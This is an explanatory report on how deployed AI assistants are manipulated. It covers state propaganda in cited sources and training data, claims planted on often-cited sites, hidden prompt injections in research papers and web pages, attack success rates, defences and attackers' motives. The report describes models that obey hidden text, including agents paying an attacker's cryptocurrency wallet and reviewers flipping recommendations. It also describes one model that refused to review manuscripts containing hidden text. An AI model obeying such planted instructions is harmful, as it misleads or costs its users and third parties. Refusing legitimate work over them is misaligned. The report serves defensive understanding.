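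Data voids do not explain all the citations of Russian sources. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The share of answers citing sources that hostile states own or influence was 4.0% in Latvian, 9.8% in English and 34.6% in Russian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to them, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions.

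The answers in the Latvian study were generally factual, so an assistant that cited state media was not necessarily repeating a lie. The citations also did not become more common as the election approached, as they might have in a coordinated campaign. The researchers, who work at a NATO-accredited centre, attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources in Russian. A voter who asks in Russian may therefore get more material from Moscow than one who asks in Latvian, even without any tampering.

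### Pravda articles in training data

These audits mostly concern assistants that search the web, so they provide little evidence about training. DFRLab investigated the training route by looking for propaganda in the Common Crawl web archive. The archive held 37 pages from Pravda's main English-language domain in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all of these had been in one monthly crawl of about two billion pages, they would have made up only 0.002% of it.

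DFRLab says this material will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its audit doesn't establish that. Developers filter the archive before training, and DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from Pravda's articles. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles. The material's tiny share of the archive doesn't rule out an effect, because Alber and colleagues found a modest one after replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical falsehoods. However, Pravda's articles aren't concentrated on one subject as those falsehoods were.

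DFRLab did find traces of other propaganda in the Llama model. When given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But in the same test, the model did not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Presence in the archive is therefore a poor guide to what a model has memorised. A model that can reproduce an article from its first sentence will also not necessarily repeat the article's claims when answering questions.

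Web design can also keep propaganda out of Common Crawl by accident. Many sites in Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media, load their articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, so it saved empty pages.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that published text can change a model through training, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They found that 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents (1.64%) in CulturaX, a public training set, matched state-coordinated media. They then gave an open model extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. News scripted by the state made its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourable, and had a stronger effect than other state media or general Chinese web text. According to a scholar's notes on the paper, just 6,400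 extra documents made Llama 2 more favourable about 80% of the time.

Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries and found that commercial models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, but it appears to hold for newer models. Solomon Messing, a coauthor, repeated the comparison in 2026 with current models and 38 countries. The correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers, measured relative to answers in English, was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

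China's state media influences models by dominating what people can read in Chinese, whether or not anyone intends to influence AI. An outsider with a few websites can't dominate in this way. The extra-training experiment also gave the model concentrated propaganda at the end of its training, whereas a developer would normally mix such text with a much larger amount of other text.

### Planting a harmless claim

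The clearest way to test whether a page changes an AI assistant's answers is to invent something, publish a page about it and ask the assistant about it. Liu and colleagues did this in April 2026 with a made-up technical concept. After checking that the web and ten AI search services had nothing on it, they published articles about it on sites that the services often cited. They included distinctive names, phrases and numbers so that they could recognise the text later. They then asked the services five questions about the concept every day for a week.

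Eight of the ten services cited the articles. The table covers answers from the day each service first did so.

| Service | Answers | Cited an article | Contained a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
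| DeepSeek, Qwen | – | Never | – |

These rates overstate the attack's success because they leave out the days before each service found the articles. Even so, Perplexity cited the articles in more than a third of its answers without repeating any planted detail, so counting citations alone would have exaggerated the articles' influence.

The invented concept was designed to be a data void. When Liu and colleagues tried to insert an opinion into an existing technology debate, only three services cited their articles. Among those three, counting again from the first citation, 19% of answers cited an article and 3.5% contained a planted detail. For an invented product, which nobody had written about before, the share with a planted detail was only slightly higher, at 4.7%. Existing coverage is therefore probably not the only factor, but the experiment was not designed to separate the causes.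 Across all three topics and the full week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a planted detail. The figures were higher for ten further invented topics, ranging from food to entertainment, with planted details in 28.8% of 2,100 answers.

The researchers' choice of site mattered more than the number of articles they published. They wrote matched pairs of articles about five obscure places and put one of each pair on a site that the services often cited and the other on a site that the services rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site showed up first every time. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear at all, and a self-hosted blog with 40 posts got no citations within a week. This may partly explain why Pravda, which publishes huge numbers of articles on its own little-read domains, accounted for so few of the citations in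 Latvia.

It is often easy to post on the sites that AI assistants favour. Of 22 publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues tried, 15 had low or moderate barriers to both opening an account and posting. A new industry, generative engine optimisation, sells placement on such sites to companies that want assistants to mention them. Liu and colleagues paid one provider $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, it had published 13 posts on five sites from accounts with a history of unrelated commercial posts. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the planted details.

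Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies behind all ten services. The makers of Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI acknowledged the report and indicated that they would take it into account in future versions.

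## What happens when a model obeys instructions hidden in what it reads?

The articles that Liu and colleagues planted contained false statements but no instructions. When a page does contain instructions, an AI assistant may follow them and do something its user never asked for, such as praising a weak research paper or paying a stranger.

### Why models confuse instructions with material

Suppose the benefits office uses a language model to summarise claimants' letters. For each letter, a program joins the office's standing instructions, the caseworker's request and the letter itself into a single sequence of tokens. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token:

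P( next token | instructions, request, letter )

Any token in the model's input can affect its output. Developers insert markers to show where each piece of text begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned how much they matter only from examples. Developers have also trained the model on many examples in which the correct response to an instruction was to carry it out. A line in a letter telling the model to describe a claim as fully documented looks much like those examples.

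Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, a similar flaw in databases, by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model receives both through the same channel, which is why the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as thoroughly.

A user who types a direct injection knows about it, but a caseworker may never see an indirect one that a claimant has hidden in a letter. People can't see white text on a white page, but software can still extract it. According to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025), the researcher Arvind Narayanan gave an early demonstration in March 2023, showing that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information.

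The office cannot learn how its model handles planted instructions by testing it on ordinary letters, because models that do well on ordinary text can differ greatly in how often they obey such instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to AI conferences. On ordinary papers, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 came closest to human reviewers in the topics they raised. The team then hid an instruction in each paper asking for a positive review. Gemini now gave 8 out of 10 or more to between 63% and 71% of the papers it had previously scored below 8, depending on the conference. Claude did so for at most 7.6% of such papers, and GPT-5.4 for at most 4.9%.

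### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that researchers were hiding such instructions in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. It found 17 of these papers, with authors from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025). The instructions were in white or microscopic text, so they could affect a review only if the reviewer gave the paper to a language model.

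Lin searched for similar wording and found it in 18 papers. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three a request to recommend acceptance, and two both. The other three contained a detailed outline of strengths for the model to praise and trivial faults for it to mention. All 18 were on arXiv, a preprint site popular with computer scientists, and Lin found none on four sites used by other fields. The true number is probably higher, since authors could hide an instruction in the copy they send to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

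One author planned to withdraw their paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would not need to benefit the author. An instruction to review a different paper, for instance, would expose a careless reviewer just as well. Lin also notes that many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another, some perhaps without much thought.

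The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ruled that hiding an instruction in a paper to get a favourable review is scientific misconduct. Although ICML had banned its reviewers from using language models that year, its *Publication Ethics* compares the practice to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer is not supposed to accept it. The organisers found a handful of cases among papers they had already accepted. They reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee but did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and people had probably booked their travel.

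Job applicants have also tried hiding instructions in their résumés to manipulate screening software. Lin mentions the practice but gives no figures for how often it works.

### Did the instructions work?

Early studies got different results on how well these instructions work, partly because language models tend to rate papers highly even without them. In a small test on two papers, *Publish to Perish* (2025) found no clear effect from the wording in the preprints, but the model had already given the papers average scores of 8.3 and 8. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reached acceptance rates of up to 100% with very simple instructions, but many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers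 anyway.

The effect is much clearer when a model starts out critical. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, tested three small models on versions of a urology paper, some with deliberate flaws. None of the models recommended acceptance until the team added hidden text, and then they nearly always did. The share of reviews that identified all the flaws fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. The study used models that are now old and only one base paper.

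Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested four widely used models on 180 medical manuscripts in July and August 2025. They asked each model whether to accept each manuscript, then hid a request for the opposite answer in the text and asked again. The recommendation changed in 84.4% of 720 tests. It still changed in 76.8% when the user told the model to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript.

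Those totals mostly measure sabotage. The models had initially accepted most of the papers, so 643 of the hidden requests were for rejection, which no author would want. Separating the two kinds of request gives a different picture of the warning:

| Hidden request | Tests | Recommendation changed | Changed despite the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the paper | 643 | 85.5% | 81.2% |
| Accept the paper | 77 | 75.3% | 40.3% |

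The warning barely helped against requests for rejection but nearly halved the success of requests for acceptance, the kind authors had planted. But there were only 77 of these, and the team did not repeat the reviews without hidden text to see how often a recommendation changed by chance. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3 flagged the hidden text in 61.1% of manuscripts but still changed its recommendation in 99.4%.

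Some newer models are much harder to manipulate in this way. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 raised its score for only 7% to 13% of the papers it had scored below 8, and usually not by enough to reach 8. The three Gemini models in the study, one of them from May 2026, were still easy to influence, so a recent model is not necessarily safe. The results also varied with the wording and position of the instruction, so a test with one instruction cannot show how well a model would resist others.

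### Conferences that used the trick themselves

For its 2026 conference, ICML hid instructions in every paper it sent to reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that each instruction told a language model to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. They caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models, and rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted.

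Before the submission deadline, the organisers had tested whether leading models would follow the instructions, and most did so more than 80% of the time. This is far above GPT-5.4's rate in the study by Li and colleagues, but the models may have differed and the instructions were of a different kind. Developers train models to resist obvious manipulation, but a request to include two harmless phrases may not look like manipulation.

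The NeurIPS conference did something similar in 2026, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. He had initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replied that researchers overwhelmingly supported it. ICML permits hidden text meant to detect AI use and forbids hidden text meant to win a good review, but a reviewer who finds hidden text has to work out who put it there.

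### Web pages that target agents

A person can still read and reject a bad review from a hijacked reviewing assistant, but a hijacked agent that runs code or makes purchases can do harm before anyone checks its work.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security vendor Zscaler found on live websites in 2026. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings and put instructions in parts of the page that people do not see. The first site posed as documentation for a piece of Python software. It told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key and to send the money to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The second imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told agents to treat it as the authoritative site.

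Zscaler sent its own agent to both sites, running it on each of 26 models. Four of the models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model did so when it had the real site for comparison. These results come from a vendor's controlled test and do not show how many real agents paid.

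According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), another vendor, Check Point, reported that its detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. A vendor can count only what its own products flag, so part of the rise could come from better detection or a change in its customers. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to attack agents this way.

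### How often do attacks succeed?

Anthropic publishes success rates for attacks on its Claude models in system cards, the documents it releases with each model. The table combines figures from VentureBeat and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Gray Swan, which built some of the tests, is a security vendor.

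| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted setting | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
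| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |

The tests differ, so the rates can be compared only within the same test. In the last test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored 2.6% and 2.8%. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 in July, and in September it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

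An adversary can repeat an attack that usually fails. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a success rate of 1% per attempt, an adversary who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent. When attackers made 100 attempts on Opus 4.5, at least one succeeded 63% of the time, while the formula predicts 99% from the 4.7% success rate of a single attempt. Some tasks probably resist almost every attack while others fail after a few, so an adversary who can choose the task will choose a weak one.

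When one page reaches many agents, the expected number of successes doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. If 10,000 agents read a page and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, the adversary can expect 100 successes. For Opus 5, the attack success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts. The average attempt therefore succeeded at least 0.13% of the time, because the chance that any of the 15 succeeds can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. A page as effective as the average attack in that test would hijack at least 13 agents, on average, over 10,000 visits.

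No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser-agent scenarios in which Anthropic's own software protected the agent, a result the table omits. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence. An adversary who searches for weak spots could succeed more often.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and Anthropic has one in reporting few. Their results are compatible, though, because a model can resist every attack in a browser test and still fail during a long task with other tools.

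### What developers can do, and what it costs

Developers can train a model to rank its sources, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text in a document has no authority. The lower success rates of attacks on newer models suggest that this training helps, but it also has to cover attacks that nobody has written yet. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated.

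Ranking instructions also makes a model less useful, since people often want it to follow instructions in a document. A caseworker might ask an assistant to complete a form according to its printed notes, and a model that ignores all such instructions would fail at this task. A model can overreact to hidden text, too. In the tests by Tomazini and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 noticed the hidden text in 19 manuscripts and refused to review them. If an assistant behaves this way on web pages, anyone who can post a comment on a page could stop it from summarising that page.

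A stronger measure is to separate reading from acting. In the benefits office, one model could read each letter and fill in a fixed form with the claimant's name, the date and the amount claimed. A second model, which doesn't receive the letter, would choose the next step using only the form. If the form had no room for free text, an instruction hidden in the letter could not reach the second model, though it could still make the first model enter a false amount. The system also couldn't handle anything the form leaves out, such as a claimant's explanation of why a document is missing.

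Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from a successful attack. To steal a file, an adversary needs an agent that reads outside text, has access to the file and can send information out. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with all three abilities, that could have let an attacker extract private data by sending a single email, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed it and knew of no customers affected. Removing any one of the three abilities would prevent such a theft, but an assistant is much less helpful if it can't read incoming email, can't open the user's files or can't send messages.

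The last common measure is to make the agent ask the user before it does anything important. This works only if the user reads the request. If an agent asks 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the user gets a harmful request about once every 25 days, and may well have stopped reading the requests by then. If the agent asks only about large purchases, it can buy a $3 licence key without asking. Invariant Labs also demonstrated in April 2025 that a malicious tool could misuse another tool the user had already approved, according to SmarterArticles.

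### Solved, or only contained?

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, called it an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. The argument is that instructions and data still share one channel, so training can make models obey planted text less often but cannot rule it out. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 is more hopeful, and a rate of zero across 129 scenarios is real progress for browser agents.

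No measured success rate, even zero, guarantees that a model will resist every possible text. But an organisation can accept an occasional successful attack if the model has little power to do harm, so the National Cyber Security Centre advises reducing the impact of attacks as well as their likelihood. The results for Opus 4.6 support this approach. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but attacks succeeded in 57.1% of cases in a graphical interface with safeguards, so the setting in which an organisation uses a model can matter more than its choice of model. If the benefits office uses a model only to decide which letters a caseworker reads first, a successful planted instruction moves one letter up the pile, but if the model can approve payments, each success costs the office money.

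## Who tampers with deployed systems, how often, and is it ever justified?

How much the benefits office should spend on guarding against hidden instructions in claimants' letters depends on who has a reason to tamper, how often they do it and which methods they use.

### Who tampers, and why

Fraudsters tamper with deployed systems for money, and one success can pay for a lot of preparation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes criminals in China who stole photographs of other people and made deepfakes that responded like live faces. The deepfakes passed the face recognition check at a government tax office, and the criminals collected $77 million by sending invoices under the stolen identities.

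Spammers earn very little from each message or vote, so they need enormous numbers of them. Reddit, a discussion site where users vote posts up or down, removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

Companies also use Reddit to try to improve their commercial rankings. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, said they would ban new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy, including posts by members who had nothing to sell. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that the moderators blamed sellers, who were secretly posting there to influence chatbots.

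Political tampering includes state propaganda aimed at chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI search summaries left false narratives unchallenged more often than search engines did. Journalists and researchers tamper to expose weaknesses. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) describes a reporter who got ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools to tell users that the reporter was very good at eating hot dogs.

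Other people tamper to protect themselves or someone else. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes EqualAIs, a project that alters photographs so that software is less likely to detect faces in them. Someone photographing a protest could use it before posting the pictures.

Protesters may simply want AI systems to work badly. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that started in January 2026, post absurd stories as if they were true, hoping that AI models will absorb them. The group had 45,000 subscribers by the summer (Tom's Guide, *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*). One post falsely announced that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after catching it from Vice President JD Vance (Gray, 2026, *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*). The website WKNA49 ran the story as news.

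Later that month, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers to search queries, told users that both men had died of rabies. It cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). DuckDuckGo fixed the answer and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked".

Knowing the motive helps a developer predict the attack. A fraudster who stands to gain millions can justify months of research, while a spammer needs a trick that costs almost nothing to repeat. An organisation can deter both by making the attack unprofitable, but that won't deter a protester who spends an evening on a joke and doesn't care which system repeats it.

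### What the records leave out

Nobody knows how often people tamper with deployed systems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that journalists, users and researchers submit the reports in the AI Incident Database. The database therefore contains only events that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. It also includes harms, such as discrimination, that can occur without an adversary.

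Counts of security incidents alone vary widely. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combines earlier reports with new ones, for a total of 32 incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a dataset of 500 attacks, just over half of them on models themselves, and warns that many more go unreported. The two collections probably use different definitions of an attack.

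Many cases presented as real-world attacks on machine learning systems are not crimes. Raff and colleagues examined eight, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Three were academic demonstrations, and three were weaknesses that outsiders had reported to the company concerned. In the seventh, Google complained in 2011 that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results. Only the eighth, a tax fraud in China, involved criminals making money.

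Databases can also misclassify an attack. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, presents the rabies answer as a case of data poisoning. But DuckDuckGo says that Search Assist writes its answers from web pages and links to the ones it used, so the false story probably came from a retrieved page. A count of poisoning attacks based on the OECD's entries would include this one by mistake.

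Surveys of the people who build these systems have a different weakness. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), 139 practitioners expressed more concern about poisoning than about evasion or backdoors, but their concern doesn't measure how often attacks happen. Some practitioners wouldn't recognise an attack. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an interview study in which 24% had heard of none of the common types.

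An attack has to pass three stages to enter a database:

recorded attacks = attacks × share noticed × share recognised as tampering × share reported

If each share were 50%, 32 recorded incidents would imply 256 attacks; at 10% each, they would imply 32,000. Nobody has measured these shares, and they surely differ between types of attack. A chatbot that announces the president's death makes the news, while a fraudulent claim approved by a model looks like any other approved claim. As late as December 2024, Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Position* that nobody had proposed a system for collecting reports of AI security incidents.

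### Real attackers use simple tricks

Many laboratory attacks use a model's gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would raise or lower the model's error. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use much simpler tactics. Its search of the AI Incident Database found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

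They then obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages, so human experts had to check them. Most of these pages were simply unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found tricks that attackers have known for decades. Real phishing pages have evaded detection by, for example, writing Facebook's name in capital letters.

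Laboratory tests also tend to measure the wrong resources. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could not see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners last. A real criminal might well prefer the quicker method. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour.

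A deployed model is also usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. The result takes time to appear and depends on more than one layer, so a spammer can't easily tell what gave a message away. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) also criticizes research that studies models in isolation. Raff and colleagues cite realistic tests in which attackers with partial knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

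### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff and colleagues conclude that most organisations do not need robust models, and they support this with a simple cost comparison. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and that all mistakes cost the same. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall if

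z < p × A

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it. Few robust models reach that threshold. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, they lose an average of 7.6 percentage points of accuracy.

But mistakes do not all cost the same, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A lender can often recover some money from an honest borrower who should not have got a loan, but not from a fraudster who has moved it abroad. Suppose a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, and let r be the robust model's accuracy on attacked inputs. The robust model is worthwhile if

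k × p × r > (1 − p) × z

The table shows what share of inputs must be attacks before a robust model is the better choice. It uses the average robust CIFAR-10 model, which has 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy.

| Cost of a successful attack compared with an ordinary mistake | If the model were 87.5% accurate on attacks | At its measured 53.4% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 8.0% | 12.5% |
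| 10 times as much | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 100 times as much | 0.09% | 0.14% |

These thresholds don't account for training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model. But a bank that loses 100 times as much to a fraudster as to an ordinary mistake might need a robust model when only about one application in 700 is an attack.

Other measures are often cheaper. An organisation can require users to register with a credit card, add hand-written rules, or retrain its model regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of decisions to estimate p. If they check 1,000 decisions and find no attacks, the organisation can be 95% confident that p was below 0.3%. This would be enough to rule out a robust model in the first two rows of the table, but the third row would require checking about 2,100 decisions.

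The sample shows only what people were doing when the organisation took it. In the benefits office, p would be zero until the phrase that gets any claim approved appeared on a forum, and could then rise to 20% within weeks. People checking the sample may also fail to recognise an attack.

Raff and colleagues name several organisations that do need robust models. Governments have other states as adversaries, banks offer attackers large rewards, and companies that supply models can expose all their customers at once. Antivirus companies need them too, because anyone can buy their software and take it apart. People did this with Cylance's antivirus software and found that it would accept a malicious file if certain harmless text was added. For the Chinese tax fraud, by contrast, Raff and colleagues would have added fingerprint checks, or had people register in person and given them a cryptographic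 key. Training the face recognition model to resist tiny pixel changes would have done little against a convincing deepfake.

### Cheap attacks on open systems

One counterargument is that attacks are getting easier and cheaper. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a researcher explains that a snippet of 11 to 15 words can be particularly effective at influencing a language model's answer if it closely resembles the user's question. Liu and colleagues paid $14 to get an invented product into an AI search service's answers. Raff and colleagues themselves expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest option as companies fix their ordinary security flaws.

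Access limits don't help much when a system depends on public data. A search assistant has to read pages written by strangers, and checking its users' credit cards won't stop a stranger from publishing a false page. The moderators of r/biohackers restricted what people could post, but only by closing two popular topics.

The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none happened. Raff and colleagues found no real case of poisoning by an adversary without inside knowledge, and consider such attacks unrealistic for most companies. But they excluded cases that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay. A backdoor that nobody has triggered also leaves no incident to record. They released the first version of their argument in 2023, before AI summaries became a standard part of web search. Their three categories of attack (poisoning, evasion, and the theft of data or models) do not clearly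 cover a false page that an assistant retrieves.

The evidence is strong that known attackers favour simple methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is several years old, but *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats its point that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade software that detects network intruders. Apruzzese and colleagues are cautious in their slides, where they write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

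The evidence that tampering itself is rare is much weaker, and Reddit's 2 million fake votes a day suggest that crude tampering is common. A company whose model evaluates registered customers can reasonably start with access limits, monitoring and human review. A company whose assistant reads the open web cannot limit access in the same way, and a model that resists small pixel changes would not help either. That company has to assume that some of what the assistant reads is false or hostile.

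### Paying for a better score

Some people who manipulate a system only want a good decision for themselves. *Strategic Classification* (Moritz Hardt and colleagues, 2016) models this behaviour mathematically. An organisation chooses a rule, and each person then decides whether a better decision is worth the effort or expense of changing their features. The organisation tries to choose a rule that will still work after people respond to it.

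Suppose a lender knows that people with a credit score of 60 or more will repay, so it sets its cut-off at 60. A loan is worth $500 to each applicant. For $50 a point, applicants can raise their scores by joining a stranger's well-kept credit card account, which doesn't change their ability to repay. Anyone who starts between 50 and 60 can reach the cut-off for less than the loan is worth to them, so the lender starts approving people who will default.

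If the lender raises its cut-off to 70, applicants who start below 60 can no longer gain by paying. The last column of the table shows the results for people who would have to pay $100 per point, perhaps because they don't know where to buy points cheaply.

| Original score | Cut-off 60, $50 a point | Cut-off 70, $50 a point | Cut-off 70, $100 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Pays $250, approved | Refused | Refused |
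| 62 | Approved | Pays $400, approved | Refused |
| 67 | Approved | Pays $150, approved | Pays $300, approved |
| 75 | Approved | Approved | Approved |

At $50 a point, the higher cut-off gives the right decision for everyone in the table, but applicants with 62 and 67 points have to manipulate their scores to get loans they already deserved. At $100 a point, the lender refuses the applicant with 62 points, who would have repaid. If one group generally faces the higher price, the lender's defence against manipulation creates a fairness gap.

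The applicant with 62 points who pays $400 has tampered with the system, but in doing so has made its decision correct. It is hard to blame them, since the lender's rule leaves them no other way to get the loan. The applicant with 55 points has a weaker excuse, because people like them caused the lender to raise the cut-off, which harms other applicants. Someone who raises their score by paying off debts hasn't tampered with the system, since they have become more likely to repay.

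### Protection from the system

Albert and colleagues go further and argue that tampering can protect people from systems that should not be used to judge them. Their main example is face recognition, which police, employers and landlords use on people who often have no say in it. People who wanted to opt out of Clearview AI, a company that collected face photographs from the internet, had to send it a picture of their government identification.

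Security researchers call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, but a face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that works against criminals also works against dissidents. Albert and colleagues quote a US defence research agency's aim of making machine learning "incapable of being deceived", and ask who would be trying to deceive it.

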